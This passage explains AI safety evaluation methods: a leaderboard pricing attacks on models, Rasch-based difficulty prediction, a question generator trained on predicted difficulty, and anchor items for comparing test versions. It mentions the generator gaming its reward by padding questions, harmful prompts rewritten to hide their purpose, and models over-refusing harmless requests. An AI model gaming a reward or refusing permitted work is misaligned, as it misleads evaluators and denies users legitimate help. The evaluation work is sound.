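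Grok 4.5 was cheaper to defeat than Gemini 3.1 Pro by all of these methods, so the order of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The amounts also include what the developer charges for each query, so a developer that halved its prices would make its model look half as secure, even with the same safeguards.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the prices are based on an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, and that the tests don't cover every kind of attack. A model that withstood every tested attack could still fail against others.

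### Questions of a chosen difficulty

When a benchmark runs out of suitable items, someone has to write new ones, and many models have to answer them before anyone knows how difficult they are. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate both steps in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*.

Researchers fitted a Rasch model to results from 172 models on 217,268 questions in 22 datasets, including AIR-Bench, to estimate each question's difficulty. They then trained a second model to predict difficulty from a question's text, so they can estimate how hard a new question is before any model has answered it.

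Finally, they trained a language model to write questions. The generator receives a target difficulty and writes a question, and the predictor estimates how difficult the question is. The reward is

reward = −|predicted difficulty − target difficulty|

If the target is 2.0, a question with a predicted difficulty of 1.7 gets a reward of −0.3, and one with a predicted difficulty of 2.0 gets zero, the highest possible reward. In an adaptive test, the target would be the current estimate of a model's ability.

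Truong and colleagues found that predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties estimated the usual way, and took far fewer resources to produce. Using IRT also cut the number of questions needed for a reliable ability estimate by about half on average, and by up to 86% on some datasets.

When tested on held-back results, the Rasch model predicted a higher chance of passing for a randomly chosen pass than for a randomly chosen failure 83% of the time. This rose to 87% when it estimated a separate ability for each AI model on each dataset. Much of this accuracy came from differences in question difficulty rather than in model ability, so it isn't evidence that the method can separate closely matched models.

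The generator's main weakness is that its reward depends on predicted difficulty rather than on how models perform. If the predictor has learned that long questions tend to be hard, the generator can get a high reward by adding irrelevant detail. The predictor is also least reliable where new items would help most. Truong and colleagues removed questions on which every model had the same result, so the predictor was never trained on one that all the models failed.

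The reward also doesn't depend on discrimination, so an ambiguous question that models pass or fail at random can earn the full reward. Truong and colleagues found no benefit from adding a discrimination parameter, probably because they had too few models, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely on safety benchmarks.

Making a safety test item harder can also change what it measures. One of the prompts that Anthropic rewrote explicitly asked for help with trafficking teenagers, and the new version no longer stated that purpose. More models may answer a request like this because the harm is harder to recognise. But if a generator keeps removing signs of harm, the request eventually becomes harmless. The pass rates would look the same whether models had missed the harm or had correctly answered a harmless request.

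Harmless requests can drift in the opposite direction. A more elaborate justification makes a request look more like an attempt to manipulate the model, so it is less clear that refusing is a mistake. People therefore need to decide the right response to each generated item, preferably before they see how models responded. Testers also need to run a sample of the items on real models and compare the observed difficulty with the predictions.

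### New items on an old scale

Replacing items makes it harder to compare scores over time. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added Hindi prompts and questions about explosives to its standard test. It ran older models on the new prompts too, to keep the comparison fair, so their scores no longer matched those in earlier system cards. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats. A comparison with an earlier model is fair only if both models take the same version of a test.

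Rerunning old models costs money and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws them. The alternative is to keep some old items in the new version. These shared questions, called anchor items, connect the two versions' scales.

Suppose a tester fits the Rasch model separately to an old and a new version of a test, with an average ability of zero in each cohort. The models that took the new version are stronger on average, so the same anchor items look easier in the new fit:

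| Anchor item | Difficulty in the old fit | Difficulty in the new fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

The items haven't changed, so the average difference of 1.2 is the distance between the two zero points. Adding 1.2 to every ability and difficulty in the new fit puts them on the old scale.

Suppose an older model has an ability of 0.9 in the old fit, and a newer one has an ability of 0.3 in the new fit. If the other items on each version have a difficulty of zero on their own scale, the older model scores about 71% on its version and the newer one about 57%. The newer model looks worse, but its ability on the old scale is 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, which is 0.6 units higher than the older model's. The older model would have scored about 43% on the new items.

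Three anchors are too few in practice. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 across items, the shift estimated from nine anchors has a standard error of 0.1. The errors build up with each new version, so the total standard error would be about 0.2 after four replacements. With the two-parameter model, the tester may also have to stretch or shrink the new scale, because its units can differ from the old ones.

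An anchor has to keep the same difficulty between versions. Suppose item 3 leaks into the newer models' training data, and its difficulty in the new fit falls to −1.7. The average difference rises from 1.2 to about 1.7, which makes every newer model look almost half a unit better than it is. A tester could notice the problem because item 3 shifted by 2.7 and the other two by about 1.2. Keeping anchors private makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking them.

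For their scores to be comparable, the two versions of a test also have to measure the same thing. Anthropic ran the same four models on its old and new harmless requests, so the models' results could link the two sets in place of shared items. But Sonnet 4.5 refused far less often than Opus 4.6 on the old requests in English and far more often on the new ones. Shifting every model's score by the same amount can't reconcile those results, so the two sets need separate scores.

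The anchor items have to separate models in both cohorts, because an item that every new model passes can't connect the scales. Testers therefore need to introduce new items while some models still fail the old ones.
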